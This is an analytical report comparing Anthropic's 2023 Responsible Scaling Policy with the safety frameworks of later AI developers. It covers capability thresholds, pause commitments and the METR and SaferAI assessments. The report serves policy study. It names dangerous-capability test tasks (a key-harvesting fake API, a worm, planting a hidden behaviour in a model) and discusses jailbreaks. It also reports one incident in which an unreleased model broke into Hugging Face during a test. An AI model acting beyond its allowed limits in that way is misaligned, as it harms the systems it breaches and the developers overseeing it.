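# What rival AI developers copied from Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy: binding commitments or vocabulary and structure

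## Anthropic's 2023 policy and how to tell whether rivals copied it

A safety framework is a document in which a company that builds advanced AI models explains how it tests them for severe risks and what it does when a test reveals one. Companies use "severe" narrowly, for risks such as a model that could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, or one that could copy itself between machines and keep running after people tried to stop it. Other policies cover everyday problems such as bias and misinformation.

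Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), on 19 September 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including these three, promised at a summit in Seoul that same month to publish frameworks. Anthropic has since taken some credit for the spread of these frameworks. How much it deserves depends on whether the others copied binding commitments or only vocabulary and structure.

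### The if-then idea

The frameworks rest on a conditional promise. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if it needs time to build them. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, describes it this way in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) and calls the capability a "tripwire". The more common term is "capability threshold", meaning a stated level of dangerous ability that triggers stricter safeguards.

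In his example, the tripwire is a model's ability to advise a malicious person, question by question, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer whose model can do this may offer it only in ways that reliably stop even determined users from getting the advice. It may keep the model only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights, the trained parameters needed to run it. A developer that cannot do both should neither release nor store the model. Neither safeguard is enough without the other. Users keep finding "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that get a model to break its rules, and anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away, so a thief could still misuse a model that no customer could jailbreak.

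Part of the appeal is political. People who expect dangerous models soon and people who never expect them can support the same promise, because it requires little beyond testing until a model reaches the tripwire. It is hard to tell when a model has reached it. In the ideal experiment, talented novices would try to build and release a real weapon with the model's help, but nobody can run that experiment. Developers mostly run quick proxies, such as question-and-answer tests in biology and chemistry, which are easier than the real task. A model that does badly on them is probably safe in this respect, but a good score is only weak evidence that a model is dangerous. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer, in which the developer acts when the tests suggest that the tripwire is near, without waiting for proof that the model has crossed it.

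The promise took its first published shape at ARC Evals, a team that tested AI models for dangerous abilities inside a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. (The team set up on its own in December 2023 and renamed itself METR.) Its outline, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), dates from 26 September 2023 and lists what a good policy should contain:

- limits, meaning the observations that would show it is unsafe to go on scaling up;
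- protections, the safeguards needed to contain the risk;
- evaluation, the procedure for catching early warnings;
- response, including readiness to pause;
- accountability, so that outsiders can see whether the developer keeps its word and can criticise changes to the policy.

The team credited the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content. It saw such policies as a first step that developers could take on their own, and said it did not expect voluntary promises to be enough.

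Anthropic's policy appeared a week before the ARC Evals outline, but Anthropic thanked ARC Evals in the policy and, in the accompanying announcement, credited the team with originating the broader framework. ARC Evals was advising several parties at the time. The British government also asked leading developers about their "Responsible Capability Scaling" policies ahead of its AI summit in November 2023, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*. The Federation, a Washington policy group, found OpenAI's December framework "structurally similar" to the ARC Evals outline, which doesn't establish that it was similar to Anthropic's policy. Even where a rival's framework does resemble Anthropic's, the two may share a source. Calling a clause "copied" therefore means only that something Anthropic published in 2023 appears in a rival's later framework, however it got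 there.

### What Anthropic promised in version 1.0

The policy covers only catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic modeled its structure on the US government's biosafety levels, the graded rules for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. An AI Safety Level (ASL) is a numbered set of safeguards, though people also use the number loosely for the models that need them. ASL-1 covers systems with no catastrophic potential, such as a chess program or a 2018 language model, and requires nothing of their developers. From ASL-2 upward, the safeguards consist of containment measures, which address the risks of merely possessing a model, chiefly theft, and deployment measures, which address the risks of its use by customers and Anthropic's own staff.

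Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2, and thought other companies' leading models probably belonged there too. An ASL-2 model shows early signs of dangerous ability without posing a real risk of catastrophe. It may repeat weapons information that a search engine would also find, or produce information that is hard to find elsewhere but too unreliable to use. For such models, Anthropic promised to protect the weights against opportunistic attackers, publish a model card (a public description of a model's abilities, limits and test results), enforce a usage policy, train the model to refuse harmful requests, run software that detects misuse, and give users a way to report problems. Anthropic noted that these measures overlapped heavily with promises it and other companies had made to the White House in July 2023, and it assured customers that their use of Claude would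 not change. The new work at ASL-2 was mostly watching for models that reached ASL-3.

A model reaches ASL-3 if it can substantially increase the risk that someone deliberately causes a catastrophe, compared with what that person could do with search engines and textbooks, or if it shows early signs of replicating itself without human help. A footnote excludes other companies' language models from this baseline, because otherwise one dangerous model on the market could be used to justify the next. Both tests cover what the model could do after further training or better tools costing less than 1% of the original training bill. Anthropic reasoned that a thief could remove trained-in refusals for less than that, so those refusals should not lower a model's level.

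Anthropic published a specific test for self-replication. It listed five tasks, including setting up a fake copy of Anthropic's own service to collect customers' access keys, writing a simple worm that spreads to undefended machines, and planting a hidden behaviour in an open-source language model. Each would take a skilled person two to eight hours. The model gets up to ten attempts at each task, with a computing budget of about $1,000 per attempt, and passes if it succeeds once. Passing at least half the tasks, meaning three of the five, triggers ASL-3.

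The policy would start to cost money with the ASL-3 safeguards. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to protect the weights well enough that non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal them and states could not do so without significant expense. This promise excluded about ten non-state groups with resources on a state's scale. Anthropic also had to restrict knowledge of its training methods to staff who needed it. Before anyone inside or outside the company used the model, world-class experts had to attack it and fail to get help that would significantly enable a catastrophe. Anthropic expected this to take at least many dozens of hours per subject. Once the model was in use, Anthropic had to detect misuse automatically, keep records of inputs and outputs for at least 30 days, and quickly fix newly found jailbreaks. The expert testing is the most instructive of these commitments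 because Anthropic promised to withhold the model if the testers succeeded, whereas many companies promise only to test. Anthropic drew this contrast explicitly in its announcement.

Anthropic promised to stop scaling, or delay release, whenever it could build stronger models but could not yet meet the safeguards for them. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its submission to the British government, calls this promise "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. When a model triggers a warning test, Anthropic checks whether the next level's containment measures exist. If they do, it switches them on and continues training. If they do not, it stops training and studies the model. If the study confirms that the model is close to the next level, training stays stopped until Anthropic has defined that level and put its containment measures in place. If the model has already passed the level,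 the company locks down access to the weights, and its chief executive and head of information security meet to consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to arrange its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause.

The testing schedule was meant to make the pause come in time. Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months to catch gains from better tools and techniques. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, roughly the amount a model would have needed had methods not improved. The warning tests were meant to trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If a model becomes dangerous at 6 units, for example, the tests should trigger at 1. A model tested at just under 1 unit raises no alarm, but its next test, at just under 4, does, which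 leaves Anthropic some room before 6. This assumes that ability grows fairly smoothly with effective compute and that the testers bring out the best a model can do. Anthropic conceded that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on a model's abilities.

The policy did not yet define the levels above ASL-3. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 abilities, and the warning tests for them, before it first trained an ASL-3 model, and to keep defining each level before training models at the level below. It tentatively suggested that ASL-4 might cover models that had become the main source of national security risk in a field such as biological weapons, or that could replicate in the real world indefinitely unless people made a focused effort to stop them.

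Anthropic could amend the policy only with its board's approval, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a say in choosing that board. It had to record changes in the published document before acting on them. A staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, would report every quarter to the board and the Trust on how well the company was keeping its promises.

### Where version 1.0 was loose

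It would be unfair to hold rivals to a stricter text than the one Anthropic wrote, and version 1.0 has several soft spots.

The most serious problem is the misuse threshold. Anthropic never defined how large a "substantial" increase in risk was, and it did not publish its first biological tests. The Federation of American Scientists objected that reasonable people would disagree over such wording, and that a company facing costly safeguards would have a reason to interpret it in its own favor. The Federation called the self-replication tests "impressively detailed", but Anthropic described the five tasks as placeholders that would almost certainly change a lot. More than two years later, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk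 was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high.

Anthropic also judged the results of its own tests. If a model triggered a warning test, the company could conclude that the test had been too cautious, write a new one and continue. It had to amend the published policy first, so outsiders could see the change, but it didn't need their approval.

Anthropic's 2023 promise about ASL-4 was vaguer than it looked, because the policy and its announcement described it differently. In the policy, Anthropic committed to defining ASL-4 abilities and warning tests before it trained an ASL-3 model. In the announcement, it went further and said it would write the ASL-4 measures by then. Version 2.1 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) named abilities that would call for ASL-4 but left the safeguards to "a future update". By then Anthropic had also changed the deadline, so that safeguards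 were due only before a model reached the threshold requiring them. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and in February 2026 it still described the higher levels as "largely undefined".

The policy also allowed for an emergency exception. If a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, were scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help in the defence, Anthropic could "envisage a substantial loosening of these restrictions". It would do this only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible. ARC Evals had suggested a broader exception, which would apply if incautious developers in general raced ahead. A developer could then keep scaling if it had exhausted other remedies and told its staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Because the original idea included an exception,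 finding one in a rival's framework is not in itself evidence that the rival weakened the idea.

The board could amend any part of the policy after consulting the Trust, which had no veto. Anthropic called the commitments its "current best guess" and said it expected to revise them rapidly. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.1 of April 2026, lists at least five revisions since the first text.

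Finally, outsiders had few ways to check compliance. The quarterly reports went to Anthropic's own governing bodies, and the company would publish test results after release "where possible". Its security appendix mentions external reviews and standard security audits, but external audits of the safety measures as a whole appear only in the sketch of ASL-4.

Version 1.0 still had substance. A company that says it will stop training under stated conditions, and budgets for it, is easier to embarrass if it breaks that promise, and the Federation counted the pause promises among its "costly signals" of seriousness. But while the policy rivals could copy had a firm structure, some of its parts were unfinished.

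### The claim under test

Anthropic intended from the start for other companies to adopt similar policies. In the 2023 announcement, it hoped for a "race to the top" in which competition would push companies to solve safety problems, and in version 2.1 it listed "exportable" among the qualities it wanted the policy to have. In February 2026, it judged that this hope had partly come true. Anthropic wrote that the RSP had encouraged other companies to adopt somewhat similar standards, and that within a few months "both OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks". The post containing this claim introduced a rewrite of Anthropic's policy that separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry.

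The sentence makes three claims. The claim about timing is nearly right, though OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind eight, which stretches "a few". The claim about influence is hard to test from published documents because ARC Evals and the British government also played a part, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in it. Anyone can check the claim about similarity by comparing the texts. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) does this and identifies eight components common to all three frameworks. But METR was looking for what the documents share, and two clauses under the same heading can differ in whether they require the company to do anything.

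### A test for telling substance from form

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt formal structures because others expect it, and keep those structures loosely connected to their daily work. In 1983 Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations in the same field come to resemble one another because of pressure from those they depend on, imitation when nobody is sure what works, and shared professional norms. Any of these could lead AI companies to publish matching documents without taking on matching obligations.

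No source supplies a ready-made way to tell one from the other, so the comparison uses a test of its own. A clause binds, for this purpose, if it has all five of these features:

1. A trigger. A reader can tell when the clause applies.
2. A consequence. The clause names what the company must then do or stop doing.
3. Obligatory wording. The company writes that it "will", "must" or "commits to" act. Words such as "may", "aim" and "expect" do not count.
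4. No waiver at will. The company cannot drop the clause by a private decision, and must at least amend its policy in public first.
5. An outside check. Somebody other than the company can find out whether it complied.

No court would have enforced version 1.0, so "binding" here does not mean legally binding. The fourth feature is also deliberately modest, testing only whether a company that abandons its promise has to do so publicly. Any company can amend its own voluntary policy, so a test that ruled out amendment would fail every policy and could not distinguish between them.

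The test applies first to Anthropic's own policy. The policy does well on wording because its main promises use firm verbs, but Anthropic said that its forecasts of future models' abilities "are not hard commitments". It passes on waiver in the modest sense, apart from its emergency exception, because amendments had to appear in the document before they took effect. The other three features vary from clause to clause.

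| Clause in version 1.0 | Trigger | Consequence | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replication threshold | Half of five published tasks | ASL-3 safeguards apply | None promised |
| Misuse threshold | A "substantial" rise in risk; tests unpublished | ASL-3 safeguards apply | None promised |
| ASL-3 weight security | Before training an ASL-3 model | No training until ready | External reviews and audits of general security |
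| ASL-3 deployment rules | Before any use of an ASL-3 model | No use until expert attackers fail | Expert testers, who need not be independent |
| Pause | A warning test fires and safeguards are missing | Training stops | None promised |
| Testing schedule | Fourfold effective compute, or three months | New tests | Results published after release, where possible |
| Amendment | Any change to the policy | Board approval after consulting the Trust | Anyone can read the new text |

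By this measure, few of Anthropic's clauses in 2023 were fully binding. Most lacked the outside check, and the misuse threshold lacked a usable trigger. It is therefore fair to judge a rival's clause by whether it binds as much as Anthropic's did, which gives four possible results. Anthropic's clause is *copied in substance* if the rival's version has every feature of the original. It is *copied in form* if the rival's version has similar terms or a similar place in the document but lacks at least one of those features. It is *not copied* if the rival has no recognisable counterpart. It is *exceeded* if the rival kept what Anthropic had and added a feature or set a plainly stricter rule, as it would by giving an independent auditor the power to verify its pause.

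Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, is an early example of how the verdicts work. It set thresholds, which it called Critical Capability Levels, and listed possible safeguards, but did not say which safeguards went with which threshold. The Carnegie Endowment primer pointed out that the company would decide this case by case, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed the pairings in advance. The verdict on this clause is that DeepMind copied the form, because it adopted thresholds like Anthropic's without committing to specific safeguards for each one.

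The test assesses only documents, and a company may keep a vague promise or break a precise one, so the companies' conduct when their models reached the thresholds needs a separate look. The Federation also worried that precise thresholds may go out of date quickly and tempt developers to tick boxes instead of using judgement. A framework could therefore lose marks here for flexibility that does some good. It should still lose those marks, because outsiders cannot hold a company to terms that only the company can assess, and Anthropic had offered its policy in 2023 as a way to set "clear expectations and accountability".

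Version 1.0 is the right comparison for the first round of frameworks, because Anthropic replaced it only in October 2024, after OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs. For later frameworks, the version of the RSP in force at the time also matters.

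## The policies that followed and how many elements they share

By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published a safety framework, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each revised theirs at least once. The dates below come from Anthropic's policy page, Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework*, and the opening pages of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) and *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

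| Date | Company | Version | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic | RSP 1.0 | First safety framework |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (Beta) | OpenAI's first framework |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 1.0 | Its first framework |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic | RSP 2.0 | Six months between tests instead of three |
| 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 2.0 | Recommended security levels for its thresholds |
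| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic | RSP 2.1 | New weapons threshold; AI research threshold split in two |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 | Rewrite around three areas of risk |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic | RSP 2.2 | ASL-3 security no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Sharper thresholds; more detail on risk assessment |
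| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | RSP 3.0 | Full rewrite, with safety roadmaps and Risk Reports |
| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic | RSP 3.1 | Clearer AI research threshold |
| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | A lower tier of thresholds; stricter weight security |
| 29 April 2026 | Anthropic | RSP 3.2 | Trust can request outside review of Risk Reports |
| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic | RSP 3.3 | Revised chemical and biological weapons threshold |
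| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic | RSP 3.4 | Newest version |

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy in under three years, Google DeepMind four and OpenAI two. OpenAI's second version came out fifteen days after RSP 2.1, so OpenAI probably wrote it mostly with RSP 2.0 in mind. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 followed RSP 2.2, and its version 3.1 came out less than two months after Anthropic's full rewrite.

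Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes the company's policy as "informed by the broader conversation" on such frameworks. A footnote lists OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's RSP updates among the documents the company has in mind, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*. That makes influence plausible, but it doesn't identify any clause that Google DeepMind took from Anthropic. Version 3.1 was still the newest edition on 23 September 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the update, is favourable overall but finds the new governance section thin and notes that the company still relies mainly on its own judgment.

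On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework and would involve outside organisations. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had concluded its Astra model might have reached the framework's highest cybersecurity threshold, and that another of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing framework. The posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026 on OpenAI's *Safety* page include a new specification for how its models should behave, but no new Preparedness Framework, so version 2, from April 2025, is still the text to compare.

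### What companies promised in Seoul

Most of the other frameworks came after sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, which Britain and South Korea co-hosted. METR counts four more signatories since then. Signatories had until the next summit, which France held in February 2025, to publish their frameworks.

The signatories also agreed on what a framework should contain. A company assesses the risks of its most capable models before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and explains how it chose them. It describes the safeguards that will keep risk below those thresholds and the steps it will take if a model reaches one. If no safeguards can keep the risk below the thresholds, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model. Signatories also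 promised to assign responsibility for this work inside the company, report publicly on how they were carrying it out, and explain what part outsiders play, if any.

This is close to the conditional promise that Anthropic had published eight months earlier, but Anthropic's thresholds describe what a model can do, while the Seoul thresholds describe risk. A company may define the Seoul thresholds by a model's abilities, an estimate of the danger, the safeguards already in place or the setting in which people use the model, so a framework with no capability thresholds could in principle satisfy the commitments.

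The promise not to develop or deploy has a clear consequence and firm wording, but the other three features of a binding clause are weak or missing. The trigger is weak because each company decides for itself what counts as intolerable, so two signatories could make the same promise and stop at very different points. The outside check is weak because a company may withhold information that it considers commercially sensitive, within limits that it judges itself. The commitments set no penalty for ignoring them.

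The commitments also complicate Anthropic's claim to have influenced the industry. A company that published after May 2024 had a list of required contents, agreed with two governments, and could have written thresholds and a pause condition without reading Anthropic's policy. This problem doesn't affect the three earliest frameworks, because the last of them, Google DeepMind's, was published days before the summit.

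### Who published and who did not

Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of the documents. Besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, they were:

- Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models;
- Naver, the South Korean internet company;
- G42, a technology group from the United Arab Emirates;
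- Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells models to businesses;
- Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia.

Magic and Naver published their policies in 2024. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42 and Cohere published theirs in February 2025, close to the deadline. xAI issued only a draft that month, promised a revised version within three months, and took until August to publish it.

Six signatories had published nothing ten months after the deadline: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. They are not all minor firms, since 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI are Chinese developers and Mistral AI is the best-known French one. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without writing a framework for severe risks. Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices, which METR lists separately from the twelve.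 Every signatory among the American companies that build the most capable models had published something.

### METR's count of shared elements

In December 2025 METR extended its earlier comparison of three frameworks to all twelve. This time it looked for nine elements and quoted the passages where they appear. The right-hand column below lists the companies in whose policies METR did not find each element.

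| Element | Policies with it | Policies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Weight security | 11 | Naver |
| Deployment safeguards | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Testing that draws out a model's full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
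| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| Updating the policy | 12 | None |

The table checks twelve policies for nine elements, and the policies contain 89 of the possible 108, or 82%. Six companies have all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon has eight, Magic seven, xAI six, Naver and Nvidia five each, and Cohere four.

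The two halting rows correspond to the two parts of the Seoul signatories' promise, not to develop and not to deploy. On METR's reading, only six of the twenty signatories, the companies with the full set, had written down conditions for halting both. Amazon, xAI and Naver have conditions for withholding a model from users but none for stopping its development. Magic and Nvidia have the reverse, and Cohere has neither.

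The policies also cover similar dangers. According to METR's summary, eleven of the twelve name chemical or biological weapons, and all but Cohere's and Naver's name cyberattacks as a separate area of concern, though Cohere's does mention malware. Six cover AI that automates AI research: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon. Cohere's policy differs most from the others because it deals mostly with harms such as child sexual exploitation material, insecure code and unlawful discrimination, which Anthropic's 2023 policy left to other documents. METR notes that Nvidia and Cohere both emphasise risks specific to a field of use and do not focus solely on catastrophes.

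These counts show whether a policy contains an element, not how strong that element is, and METR's definitions are generous. For accountability, which all twelve policies have, METR looks for "intentions to implement" internal and external oversight. A company that plans to consider an outside audit would count, as would one that has hired an auditor. For capability thresholds, xAI is among the nine although its policy describes thresholds that the company "may utilize", wording that would not satisfy the third feature of a binding clause. METR does not claim to measure strength. It says that indexing the documents does not amount to endorsing them, and that some of the policies differ substantially.

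METR drew up its original list of elements in August 2024 from the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so those three were likely to have nearly all of them. For the other nine companies, the count measures how closely they followed the pattern of the first three. By that measure, Meta, G42 and Microsoft followed it completely and Cohere hardly at all.

METR used RSP 2.2, OpenAI's version 2 and Google DeepMind's 3.0. About two months later, Anthropic replaced RSP 2.2 with a quite differently designed policy, so Anthropic's nine out of nine applies to a text no longer in force.

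### How much the shared elements contain

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, assessed the same twelve companies in much more detail. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined what each company's framework commits it to do. They adapted risk management practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance into 65 weighted criteria for AI. They then scored every framework on every criterion, 780 scores in all, and published a quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each score so that readers can see where they disagree.

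Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. An imaginary company that had adopted, for each criterion, the best practice found at any of the twelve would score 54%, three times the median. The researchers call this figure the "peer ceiling". It is evidence against the objection that the standard is impossibly high, because each of those practices is already in at least one company's written policy.

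| Area | Peer ceiling | Median | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides, and who checks | 75% | 20% | 55 |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 54% | 21% | 33 |
| Identification: which risks to look for | 47% | 16% | 31 |
| Analysis: thresholds and acceptable risk | 39% | 17% | 22 |

Governance shows the widest gap. Companies can borrow arrangements such as audit and risk officers from older industries, so immature science probably doesn't explain low scores there. But the median company scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, a post that only Anthropic described in detail. In analysis, by contrast, even the pooled best practices reach just 39%. Nobody yet has a good method for stating how likely a catastrophe is or how much a given safeguard reduces the danger, and Stelling and colleagues accept that some of the work in this area may require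 methods that still have to be invented.

The peer ceiling is 20 points above Anthropic's own score of 34% because the other eleven companies did better than Anthropic on particular criteria. Sixteen of the 65 best scores come from companies outside the five leading developers. Neither result would be possible if the later frameworks were only thinner copies of Anthropic's. Some companies with weak policies overall wrote individual clauses that the leaders lack, and these clauses are candidates for the verdict "exceeded".

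Stelling and colleagues acknowledge three main limits: a company's documents may not reflect what it does, the scoring involves subjective judgment, and they assess whether a commitment is present, not whether it is a good one. The third limit makes their method more like METR's than the scores suggest. The main difference is that METR looks for thresholds, while SaferAI looks for a series of more specific things, such as a stated limit on acceptable risk and measurable signs that a model is nearing it.

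Siméon Campos co-wrote the study and was also first author of the 2025 proposal from which its criteria derive, so SaferAI is grading companies against its own idea of good practice. Somebody who thinks nuclear power is a poor model for AI would weight the criteria differently. The study's 34% score for Anthropic dates from 2025, before the policy was rewritten in February 2026, so it doesn't show whether the rewrite made the policy stronger or weaker.

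### Many elements, little content

METR's tally is 82% full, while SaferAI's median score is 18%. Both results can hold because a company can have a section on nearly every subject and still leave out most of the specifics. For example, the Seoul signatories promised to say which risks they would find intolerable, but every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition.

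Stelling and colleagues found the same looseness in how the frameworks describe what a company would do. Most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps, including a pause, and leave it unclear who has the final say. Companies also tend to promise that they will develop safeguards later, without specifying them. The researchers conclude that the current frameworks may serve better for a company's own planning than for holding it accountable to outsiders.

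The 18% measures how far the median company meets SaferAI's criteria, which come from high-risk industries, not how much of Anthropic's policy it copied. Anthropic itself scores only 34%, so a rival could have copied the RSP word for word and scored no higher. The median company gets a little over half of Anthropic's score with a framework that covers most of the same headings, which is what one would expect if the structure had spread further than the substance. But the score is an average over 65 criteria, some of them on matters that Anthropic's 2023 policy never addressed, so it cannot show which of Anthropic's own clauses other companies adopted.

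The low scores also have a more charitable explanation. Aviation and nuclear power built their rules over decades, largely by studying accidents, whereas the oldest AI framework was about two years old when SaferAI scored it. The researchers make this point themselves. It may explain why the whole field scores low, Anthropic included. It explains less well the gap between the median company and its peers, since they were all working at the same time and could read each other's documents.

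### Where the law now requires a framework

Since 2025, some of the resemblance has come from legal requirements. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and a developer can show that it complies by signing the accompanying Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that, among other things, defines measurable tiers of risk by what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached, according to the passages that METR quotes. California's SB 53 obliges large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers, among other subjects, their thresholds for catastrophic risk. A company that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues point out that the law leaves unclear what counts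 as a violation. The voluntary frameworks themselves served as a foundation for both laws and for New York's RAISE Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI. A company that has thresholds in 2026 may therefore have them because legislators turned an idea of METR's and Anthropic's into a legal duty.

These laws could give an outsider the power to check and punish companies, which the voluntary policies most lacked. How much they do so depends on which document a company submits. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates as its framework under the California law and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) wrote in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" and includes internal practices that go beyond the legal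 requirements. Presumably, then, California could fine OpenAI for breaking a promise in the legal document but not for breaking one that appears only in the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance framework for SB 53. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, calls it a weaker alternative to the RSP and says it contains no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses its models internally. If he is right, some of Anthropic's most important promises are in the document that no regulator enforces.

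## Capability thresholds

The safeguards in a safety framework depend on its capability thresholds, so if a company words a threshold so vaguely that no model ever clearly reaches it, the safeguards tied to it never take effect. By METR's count, nine of the twelve frameworks have thresholds, some precise and some vague.

A threshold for misuse has five parts:

- the threat, meaning the harm the company wants to prevent and how large it must be;
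- the actor, meaning the person the model might help;
- the degree of uplift, meaning how much the model must help;
- the baseline, meaning the tools that person would have without the model;
- the test evidence, meaning the results that would show that a model has reached the threshold.

Changing any one part of a threshold's definition can move the threshold a long way. A model may help a biology undergraduate a great deal but a virologist hardly at all. It may also provide much more help than a search engine but no more than the chatbots already on the market.

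### Biological weapons

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording of Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds. The table below breaks down that wording and the headline definitions in Meta's and Microsoft's frameworks. Where a company has two levels, the table shows the lower one. The Google DeepMind entry comes from version 3.0 of its framework, which the company replaced in April 2026. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

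| Company | Threat | Actor | Degree of uplift | Baseline | Test evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (RSP 3.2) | Chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | People with a basic technical background | "Significantly help" | None in the threshold's wording | No test fixed in advance |
| OpenAI (version 2) | Known biological or chemical threats | "Novices" with a basic relevant background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Tools available in 2021 | Own tests, no pass mark |
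| Google DeepMind (3.0) | CBRN harm "at severe scale" | People with low to medium resources | Uplift in "reference scenarios" | None in the threshold's wording | Own early-warning tests, no pass mark |
| Meta | Known weapons of medium impact | People of low or moderate skill | Must "uniquely enable" a threat scenario | What people could do without the model | Whether the model enables a whole scenario |
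| Microsoft | CBRN weapons | Anyone trying to build and use one | Significant uplift | None in the headline definition | No pass mark |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds are most alike in how they describe the person who might misuse a model. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy refers to people with "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)", and OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with "a basic relevant technical background". The similarity probably isn't chance, but the two companies published their revised weapons thresholds only about two weeks apart, so the wording doesn't show who copied whom. Both say they discuss such questions at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, among other places.

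No developer has defined how much uplift is enough to cross a threshold. "Significantly help" and "meaningful assistance" are as vague as "substantial" was in Anthropic's 2023 policy. Stelling and colleagues scored eight of the twelve companies at 10% or less for quantifying their thresholds, and they cite "meaningful uplift" as a typical undefined phrase.

OpenAI chose a better baseline than Anthropic. It compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and this baseline stays fixed. With a moving baseline, a company could compare each new model with last year's chatbots, find a small improvement every time, and never reach the threshold, however large the total improvement. Anthropic saw this problem in 2023 and excluded other companies' language models from its comparison, but the sentence stating its current threshold gives no baseline. Meta's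 baseline moves, since a model must "uniquely enable" an outcome, which becomes harder as other tools improve.

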